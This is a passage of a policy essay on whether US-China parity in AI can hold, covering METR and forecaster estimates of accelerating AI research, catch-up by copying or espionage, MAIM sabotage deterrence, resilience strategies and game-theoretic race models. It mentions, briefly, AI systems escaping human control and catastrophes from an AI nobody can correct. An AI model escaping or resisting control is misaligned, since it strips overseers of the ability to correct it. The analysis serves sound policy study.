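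Other results from the same test point to slower progress. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. Frontier companies also work at a far larger scale than the one chip used in the test.

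Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, draw much bolder conclusions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate from METR's figures that AI has been progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

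Their record gives some reason for caution. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Nine months after that first check, they and their colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Forecasts that shift this much in a year, in both directions, are a poor basis for a policy that works only if AI advances at one particular pace.

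The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent sceptic, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. The chess argument is the weakest because, as Ord notes, chess ratings are logarithmic.

Thorstad's other two objections are serious, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly quantify them. They calculate that progress would speed up by itself if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports implied a gain of about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, though that gain seemed to be rising.

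That estimate dates from September and leaves out gains from choosing experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that including those gains would make progress self-sustaining across most of the plausible range, but only in a company where AI directs all the research. If a third of the research budget still went to people and experiments took more than about 30 percent, progress would not sustain itself.

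AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing. An intelligence explosion within a year or two is likely enough that a government relying on parity has to plan for it.

### What pulls a follower back

A follower can copy the leader's advances instead of discovering everything itself. If copying an advance takes d months, and the leader doubles its capability every D months, the leader will be 2^(d/D) times as capable as it was when it made the advance by the time the copy works.

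| Time needed to copy | Capability doubles every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Three months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Seven months | 1.5 | 5 | 128 |

Copying from published research usually takes months. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model only four months after o1, but if capability doubled every month, a four-month delay would leave the leader 16 times as capable as the follower. Companies also have good reason to publish less as their findings become more valuable. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers.

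Chinese developers already seem to be shortening their lag by training on the outputs of rivals' models, but they can do this only with models they can query. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion could keep its best system for its own research, leaving Chinese developers to learn from an increasingly outdated model. The company would lose some sales by delaying release, but it might not mind much if it expected to have a far better system within weeks.

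Open models do less to close this gap. They help weaker developers reach the level of the best open model, but most of the best open models are already Chinese. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, that would change, because Chinese developers could study and modify it directly.

Hiring transfers unwritten knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed. But it takes months to recruit people, move them to another country and let them change how a laboratory works. If AI did most of the research, a departing employee might understand less of what made the newest system work.

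Espionage is the only one of these channels that could keep up with a very fast jump. A spy could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in far less time than training the model would take. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company built one soon, and might get the weights as well. The weights would be much more useful if time were short, because with only the recipe China would still have to find enough chips and train the model.

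A single theft wouldn't restore parity for long. Suppose the leading American company's model doubles in capability every month, and China takes one month to get a stolen copy running. The American model would by then be twice as capable as the copy. If China has fewer chips, so that its model doubles only every two months, the American model would be 5.7 times as capable after another three months. China would have to keep stealing new models, while the American company would have a strong incentive to tighten its security.

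### Whether secrecy would hide a jump

A follower that doesn't know about a jump is unlikely to make a special effort to catch up. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it called it plausible that its research was more than twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

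The two versions differed only slightly, and this company had invited inspectors in, but the case still shows how a company could pass an important threshold months before outsiders found out. At today's pace, such a delay hides only a modest improvement. If capability doubled every month and a company kept its newest system internal for three months, that system would be eight times as capable as the one its rivals could see.

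A sudden jump would be hard to keep completely secret. Employees talk, and a company raising money has to tell investors about its progress. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Chinese intelligence may know much more than the public does. Beijing would therefore probably learn that something had happened, but could easily misjudge how large the jump was.

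Even with perfect access, neither government would know what came next. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability nobody has reached. He suggests making companies report how long each round of improvement takes, so that governments could at least see whether the rounds were getting shorter.

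### The speeds at which parity holds

Parity can survive the current acceleration. If the whole American frontier advanced at twice the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a lag of four to eight months would equal about 9 to 19 points. Except in cyber operations, a follower that far behind would probably still have time to copy an advance or find a defence before the leader could use that advance to disarm it.

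If capability doubled every three months, a seven-month lag would make the leader five times as capable as the follower. Parity might hold if the follower could copy advances within a month or two, but parity would then depend on theft or continued access to the leader's models. A leader that blocked both could end parity without another breakthrough. The follower's government would also have little time to decide whether a gap in test scores had become a military danger.

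If capability doubled every month or faster, today's near-tie would not last. A seven-month lag would make the leader more than a hundred times as capable as the follower, and a three-month lag would make it at least eight times as capable. The follower might reach the leader's old level a few months later, but that could be long enough for the leader to attack its computer networks or command systems. Rough parity would then survive only if the follower had a way to retaliate that the leader's AI couldn't defeat in that time.

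## What could play the part of retaliation in AI

Parity lasts only if a country that tried to dominate would fail or suffer too much harm. Fear of retaliation has discouraged nuclear rivals from trying. Some strategists want countries to threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. Others want countries to become resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough and still be able to retaliate.

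### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They fear that a country racing to superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and will endanger everyone, itself included, if the system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct it. They expect other governments to find both outcomes intolerable and to disable the project before either can happen.

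The clearest trigger for sabotage is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. AI now speeds up human researchers, which would not be a reason to attack.

A government could escalate against a rival in steps, starting with covert operations to spoil a training run, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

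Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is the default, because governments already have the motive and the means. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers already prepare operations against rivals' technology even when there is no crisis. If every government expects others to sabotage an outright bid for dominance, none should attempt one.

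Governments would still have to maintain the standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would have to leave their own AI projects vulnerable enough to sabotage, since the threat of sabotage would not deter a government whose project was safe from it.

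### When to attack

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique of MAIM in March 2025. One of their main objections, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that AI research has no obvious threshold at which a government should attack. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same concern in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but if AI does 80 percent of a company's research one month and 85 percent the next, its rival has no clear point at which to act.

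Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that AI sabotage lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible threat, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it meets the other three: the means of retaliation survive an attack, retaliation succeeds, and the weapons stay under human control. In a comment on their essay, a defender of MAIM replies that the gap between the countries matters more than any absolute level of AI, and that neither side would have much reason to attack if the gap seemed sure to stay small. The commenter also counts stealing the leader's model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

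Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has tested them by bringing down the power grid. This shows that a government can leave its response unclear, but it doesn't help much with the problem of the trigger. The United States would certainly notice if its power grid went down, whereas China might not notice when an American company stopped needing human researchers.

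In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can't observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, apparently because American intelligence hadn't warned them what the company had achieved. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough could happen faster than they can report it. Better spying creates another problem, because a government can use the same access to steal secrets and speed up its own programme.

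Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, which Washington mistakes for a surge towards superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even if the spies were good. Suppose American intelligence examines 200 suspicious projects, ten of which are about to produce a jump. It recognises nine of the ten, but also mistakes one in ten of the harmless projects for a threat, which adds 19 false alarms. Only nine of its 28 warnings, about a third, would be right.

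Inspections would reduce the number of false alarms, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. David Abecassis finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. A government can't credibly threaten to punish an activity it can't detect, so it can't use that threat to obtain the inspections that would let it detect the activity. It could instead make a threat unrelated to AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments won't accept intrusive inspections without strong pressure. But each side would be applying that pressure while it could see very little of the other's AI work, and it might mistake a refusal for proof of guilt.

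Even inspectors may be unable to tell whether a company has crossed the line, since Anthropic itself wasn't sure in August 2026 whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. Fully automated research should be easier to recognise than a doubling, but a government that waited for it would act very late. Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. A government could monitor those more easily, but enforcing that line would mean forbidding advanced AI altogether and losing some of the benefits that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep.

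### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks might reach more of them, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers also track a model closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Abecassis has seen both sides use sabotage in simulations of a race to superintelligence. It slowed their projects, but he had yet to see it stop one.

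Slowing a project may still be worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a country determined to win would have to divert money from research to protection. If it carried on despite the warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. It might also switch to less alarming methods than fully automated research.

How much a delay helps depends on how far behind the saboteur is. Suppose the leader needs six more weeks of work, and its rival destroys three weeks' worth every four weeks. The leader then finishes in 12 weeks instead of six. That six-week delay is little help to a rival that was seven months behind. To catch up, the rival would have to set the leader back by about seven months while keeping its own research going, and the leader would presumably be sabotaging that research in return.

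A threat merely to disrupt the project may not discourage a country from starting it, either. Rehman and colleagues note that a country loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. Apart from the wasted money, it therefore loses little by trying. To deter a country that badly wants superintelligence, a rival would probably have to threaten things the country values more than its data centres, which would mean relying on the most dangerous steps of the escalation ladder.

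The saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that attacks small enough to hide may have only limited effects. Crippling the American AI industry by physical force would take a much larger attack, which nobody could carry out anonymously, so the most effective attacks are also the most likely to start a war.

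An American threat to destroy China's AI industry in return might not be enough to stop China from sabotaging America's. Mueller compares the situation to chess, in which a losing player may trade a rook for the opponent's queen. A China that had fallen far behind could accept the ruin of its own AI programme if America's were ruined too. In a close race, each country would have more to lose from such a trade, so rough parity might make sabotage less attractive.

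In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands alone to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplies these to get about a 25 percent chance that this dynamic slows AI by six months or more.

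By his own definitions, the chance of such a delay is higher than 25 percent. His second step already includes the delay, so the delay has a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also gives way. Neither figure includes the case in which Chinese threats work without an attack, although that would be the best evidence of deterrence. The individual numbers are guesses, but they suggest that damaging attacks are more likely than a resulting settlement.

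### Striking first instead of surviving a strike

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, because the other's second-strike capability would survive, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this description. They call MAIM a form of preemption, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say it depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who carried out an attack. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its example tells us little about what would happen if a country tried the same thing against China or the United States.

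The reversal changes how long a government can wait. A secure nuclear force still works after an attack, so a president who receives an ambiguous warning can take the time to check it. But sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country which reaches superintelligence first could probably block any later attack on its project. Sabotage therefore stops being a credible threat just as the evidence becomes clear, so governments have to act on weaker evidence or not at all.

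In nuclear terms, MAIM has poor crisis stability, and Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that expects sabotage has reason to speed up its AI project, hide it, or attack the saboteur first. Its rival knows this and so has reason to act even sooner. The project is like a missile in an exposed silo, which is valuable only if its owner uses it before the enemy destroys it.

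Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence itself creates these pressures. A frightened government might attack whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM, and might do so with less warning if the two sides had never discussed their red lines. This is their best argument, since a rival's uncertain intelligence about the other side, for example, would be just as dangerous without MAIM. The argument supports discussing red lines and finding limited ways to respond. It is weaker support for keeping AI projects easy to attack, because an easy target is more tempting in a crisis.

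MAIM is also intended as a temporary substitute for retaliation, whereas nuclear deterrence has worked for decades. It is meant to hold off a dangerous race for some years while governments work toward an agreement and build a more reliable system of verification.

### Resilience and staying even

Mazarr calls his own proposal, which he published in 2026, Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

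1. The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.
2. Each learns as much as it can about the other's progress, and about dangers such as terrorists misusing AI or systems escaping control.
3. Each keeps investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. Each prepares its whole society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI.

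He considers the last element the most important. It includes much better cybersecurity, plans for running essential services when their computer systems fail, and protection for data centres. He also wants the country to keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with using superintelligence against it. In this respect his proposal resembles nuclear deterrence more closely than MAIM does.

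Mazarr wants the United States to avoid surrendering a significant lead to China. He considers how well a society uses AI as well as how capable its models are, so a country can stay even without matching every model. His position is close to rough parity, although he expects the United States to remain strong and doesn't ask it to give up a lead of its own.

He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. Even where AI does help, scientists must still check discoveries and factories must still make products. If he is right, neither country could suddenly come to dominate the other, and neither would have a good reason to start a war over AI. The greater danger would be a series of smaller emergencies,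 such as an attempt to make a lethal pathogen, which bombing a rival's data centres wouldn't prevent.

The evidence for uneven progress is good, since American models lead by much more in cyber operations than in ordinary coding. Gradual progress looks less certain now that METR has measured the acceleration at Anthropic. Mazarr concedes that a single threshold on the way to superintelligence could tempt leaders to act violently. He says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for that case, but a country would have them only if it had prepared them in advance.

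*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and however fast it advances, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, even as those forces change quickly. The strategy's purpose is similar to that of riding out an attack in nuclear strategy, which means absorbing the attack before retaliating.

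Mueller's chapter, which appeared seven months earlier, explains how a country could protect an AI industry and what it would cost. The country could intercept attacks, conceal or harden its facilities, avoid depending on any single one, and keep enough spare capacity to recover. Most of these measures don't threaten a rival, a considerable advantage over sabotage. But the country pays for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Private companies may resist spending money on spare capacity that slows them down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive strategy, which might appeal to companies more than an argument about preventing war.

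Protecting nuclear forces supports parity by making a country harder to dominate, but protecting data centres makes a country harder to sabotage even if it is using them to seek dominance. If AI can't defeat nuclear retaliation, secure data centres do little harm and give a nervous rival one fewer tempting target. If it can, secure data centres could shelter the kind of project that Hendrycks and colleagues want others to be able to stop.

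The same conflict arises over secrecy. Hiding a data centre makes it harder to attack, but also makes it harder for a rival to check that nothing dangerous is happening inside. Mueller observes that a country can't both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable. A government that wanted parity would therefore do best to protect its nuclear forces and command systems first, since they need protection in either case, and to be more cautious about hiding its AI projects.

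### Six weeks' warning

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company is six weeks from building a system that could make AI research many times faster. China is several months behind. Its analysts think the report is probably right, but they don't know what the system would mean for China's nuclear deterrent.

Under MAIM, Beijing would warn Washington that it regarded the project as a threat, and demand a halt or an inspection. If Washington refused, China would begin with covert sabotage and escalate if the work continued. Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be time for this, because in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. The six weeks might then be only the start. But if the first jump were dangerous, there would be too little time for the full escalation ladder. If Beijing spent two weeks checking the report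 and each step took two weeks to show results, it could try only two steps before the deadline, and its generals would have a strong argument for skipping the mild ones.

A rough calculation shows how low the risk of war would have to be for an attack to make sense to Beijing. Suppose a report of a jump has a one in three chance of being right, as in the earlier example of false alarms, and sabotage would stop a real jump half the time. An attack would then prevent a jump one time in six. If a jump would certainly lead to American domination, and Beijing considered domination as bad as war, an attack would make sense only if it had less than about a 17 percent chance of starting a war. If a jump would lead to domination only one time in five, that limit falls to about 3 percent.

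Covert sabotage might stay below such a limit, but it would be less likely to work than a missile attack on American soil, which would surely exceed it. Beijing could make a terrible mistake by attacking a project that was never going to succeed, or one that would only have produced a better commercial model. It could also attack the right project but delay it by only a few weeks while the Americans moved the work somewhere safer.

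Mazarr wrote for Washington, but Beijing could use his advice just as well. China would hold off from attacking and ask what was happening through whatever channels the two governments had set up. Meanwhile it would look for better intelligence and speed up its own work. It could move mobile launchers, send submarines to sea, disconnect military systems from outside networks and repair known software flaws. Six weeks is enough for those steps, but not for building new submarines or preparing a whole society for cyberattacks.

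Under Frelinger and Mueller's approach, China would do most of the work in the years before the warning. When the warning came, it would already have defences against AI-enabled attacks and plans for keeping its forces working under them. This approach would rely less than Mazarr's on American promises or gradual progress. However, Chinese engineers would have to prepare for weapons that nobody had yet built, using weaker AI than the Americans would have when they built them.

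If Beijing waits, the report is true, and the new system quickly finds a way to disable China's nuclear forces, Beijing will have given up its last chance to prevent domination. An American promise of restraint might be worthless by then. Even sensible precautions carry some risk, since Washington could take Chinese submarines leaving port as a sign that China was about to attack.

Waiting leads to disaster only if the report is right, the jump threatens China's ability to retaliate, and the United States exploits that before China can adapt. Sabotage can lead to war even if the report is false. So Chinese leaders would be safer waiting unless they have strong evidence that their deterrent is about to fail.

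They might also try to steal the new model. Mueller suggests that China may prefer to follow closely and use American discoveries, in which case spying would serve it better than destroying their source. A stolen copy could soon fall behind, but it might keep China close enough to find countermeasures, with less risk of war than attacking a data centre.

A leader's choices in those six weeks would depend mostly on what the country had done beforehand. If China's submarines were easy to find and its command system was easy to hack, its leaders might think sabotage was necessary even if the report was doubtful. If the submarines were quieter and the command system was well isolated, they could use the six weeks to find out whether the report was true.

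## Whether being level makes rivals race more or less

A government that trusts its deterrent can wait for better intelligence about a rival's AI project, but it still has to decide how hard to push its own. If parity makes both countries push harder, it would speed up the competition that its supporters hope to calm. Scholars disagree about whether it does, partly because some study whether close rivals have more reason to call off a race, while others study how close rivals behave when they can't call it off.

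### The prize and the bullet

After DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that if China really had caught up, both countries should race less. Many Americans concluded instead that the United States had to race harder.

They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead should run, because the opponent has almost no chance. Two runners who start level should also run if they have no other choice. But if they can agree to cancel the race, so that nobody gets the money or the bullet, they should cancel it. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

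1. Winning the race would bring dominance, and losing it would bring ruin.
2. When the two countries are close, each has a serious chance of losing.
3. Each country fears ruin more than it values dominance.
4. The two countries can call off the race and keep the present balance of power.

How evenly matched two countries must be for both to want to cancel the race depends on how much they fear ruin. If ruin is nine times as bad as dominance is good, racing is worthwhile only if a country has more than a 90 percent chance of winning, so two countries with chances of 70 and 30 percent would both want to cancel. If ruin is only one and a half times as bad, the threshold is 60 percent, and the country with a 70 percent chance would keep racing. The weaker country wants to cancel in both cases, but parity matters because a truce also needs the stronger country's consent.

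Goldstein and Salib add that ending the race for dominance wouldn't require giving up faster growth or new medicines, since both countries could still develop AI together. That makes a truce more attractive, even to a country that expects to win. In late 2026, though, American leaders could conclude from their lead of some months and their much larger supply of chips that they are far ahead.

The argument also depends heavily on the option to cancel the race. Without it, Goldstein and Salib say, level runners should "run like mad". A runner might agree to cancel and then keep running in secret. Goldstein and Salib recognise this danger and propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would stay ahead of any secret project.

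### Races with momentum

Goldstein and Salib concede that the AI race may have no finish line. The further ahead a country gets, the more it might gain from each further improvement in its AI, an effect they call momentum. In their example, AI that is 5 percent better than the rival's brings an extra 5 percent of world output, while AI that is 10 percent better brings an extra 20 percent.

Those figures fit a curve on which the gain is 0.2 times the square of the lead. The first percentage point of lead is worth 0.2 percent of world output, and the eleventh is worth 4.2 percent. Two level countries are on the flattest part of the curve, where extra effort gains very little. Each can also cancel the other's effort by matching it.

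Momentum could calm a close race even without an agreement, because it makes effort least useful when rivals are tied. In the footrace, effort is most useful in a tie, since a single stride decides who lives when two runners are level near the finish. Which of these describes a given race depends on whether a narrow win is enough.

A government that expects a lead to grow might value even a 1 percent lead, which brings little by itself, as a step toward 10 percent. A rival can remove this temptation by matching the extra effort, but only if it notices in time and has the means to respond. China might not notice in time, because an American company could keep a new system internal for months, and it might be unable to respond because it is short of chips. If chance breaks the tie and opens a wide gap, the follower has a strong reason to close it and the leader has a strong reason to widen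 it.

### A race that nobody can cancel

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with no option to stop, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

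A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and has a safety level of *s*. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and a leader more careful than that would tempt the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.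 In an exact tie, neither team takes any precautions.

Adding teams makes a close finish more likely. With enmity at its maximum and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. For two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance falls to 50 percent. These percentages depend on the model's scales and aren't forecasts. But the higher risk when teams know more about capability is a problem for a parity policy, which depends on both governments knowing how close they are.

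The number of teams is also a problem for parity, because each country has several AI companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached AGI. Two governments that wanted a truce would therefore have to restrain companies racing each other within their own countries.

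Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict Goldstein and Salib, but their payoffs also show why level teams would want a truce. Two level teams with maximum enmity race to certain disaster and get nothing. If they could commit to full safety and toss a coin for the right to build the AI, each would expect 0.5. A team with a lead of 0.1 would also accept the coin toss, since it would expect only 0.1 from racing, but a team with a lead of 0.8 would refuse. Being close therefore makes the race more dangerous and an agreement more valuable. The model's teams end in disaster because they have no way to make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, as something teams could consider once they trusted each other more.

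### RAND's game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study both restraint and racing in a simple game where two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B.

If both countries accelerate or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x* of being first, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war between great powers, or an AI that nobody can control.

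If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile if (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is greater than *c*. With A = 100, B = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the product is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so accelerating is worthwhile if *c* is below 12. The table shows the expected result of each choice with these numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
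|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 70 | 58 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 82 − *c* | 70 − *c* |

If *c* is 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, and 62 instead of 50 if the rival accelerates. So both accelerate and get 62, though each would have got 70 if both had held back.

If *c* is 20, a country whose rival holds back gets 70 by holding back too and only 62 by accelerating. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable. If its rival accelerates, a country gets 12 more by accelerating too, however large *c* is, because the rival has already imposed the shared cost. Game theorists call a game with two such stable outcomes a coordination game.

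In a coordination game, a country's best choice depends on how likely its rival is to hold back. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how likely that has to be, but their payoffs imply a threshold. Holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival does the same is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) divided by *c*. With *c* at 20, the threshold is 12/20, or 60 percent. The next table shows how the main disagreements about AI change the result.

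| Assumption | Accelerating against a restrained rival pays if *c* is below | Confidence needed to hold back when *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12 | 60% |
| Losing means domination (B = 10) | 18 | 90% |
| Second place is nearly as good (A = 80, B = 60) | 4 | 20% |
| A country that holds back rarely wins (*x* = 0.1) | 24 | No amount is enough |
| It notices quickly and catches up (*x* = 0.45) | 3 | 15% |

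Fear of lock-in increases the difference between A and B, so it makes racing more tempting. Greater shared risk raises *c* and makes restraint easier. If *c* were 60 in the original example, 20 percent confidence would be enough.

The effect of parity is harder to see because the game already assumes it, giving both countries an even chance when they behave alike. Suppose instead that one country would win 90 percent of the time if both held back, and that accelerating multiplies a country's odds by the same factor as before. Accelerating would raise the leader's chance from 90 to 95.5 percent, a gain worth 3.3 points, and the follower's from 10 to 20.6 percent, worth 6.4 points. For level countries, it was worth 12. By this calculation, parity makes racing more tempting, because extra effort changes the chance of winning most when the contest is close.

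Parity could have the opposite effect if it also narrowed the gap between A and B. When two countries are level, the loser may finish only a few weeks behind, and if nothing irreversible happens in those weeks, second place is nearly as good as first. Abraham and colleagues keep A and B fixed, so their game leaves out this benefit of parity. They also acknowledge that the shared cost might be higher when both countries accelerate than when only one does. If the second country's acceleration added more than 12 to the cost, holding back would be the better response even to a rival that was racing.

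### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is hopeless because each side gains by breaking it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of catastrophe makes the contest a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters who trust each other can catch a stag together, while a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for a rabbit. RAND's payoffs produce a similar coordination game when *c* is high. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the stag hunt structure a trust dilemma.

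In the post's model, nothing changes if neither country builds superintelligence. If one country builds it, there is a probability *q* that the country loses control of it and both suffer a catastrophe, worth D. Otherwise the builder gains W and its rival loses as much. A country whose rival has paused should pause too if *q* times the size of D is greater than (1 − *q*)W. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the country should pause when *q* is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

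The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence can't work for AGI because building it is the same as using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In the post's model, the threshold is 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One commenter objected that control of a vast future could be as good as extinction would be bad. That might matter to a philosopher adding up all future value, but the commenter also noted that political leaders rarely reason that way.

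Passing the threshold isn't enough to make a pause likely. At exactly 10 percent in the example with a ninefold catastrophe, a country would have to be certain that its rival would pause. At 20 percent, it would need to be only 44 percent confident if the two were level. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part, but its low thresholds make an agreement look easier than it is.

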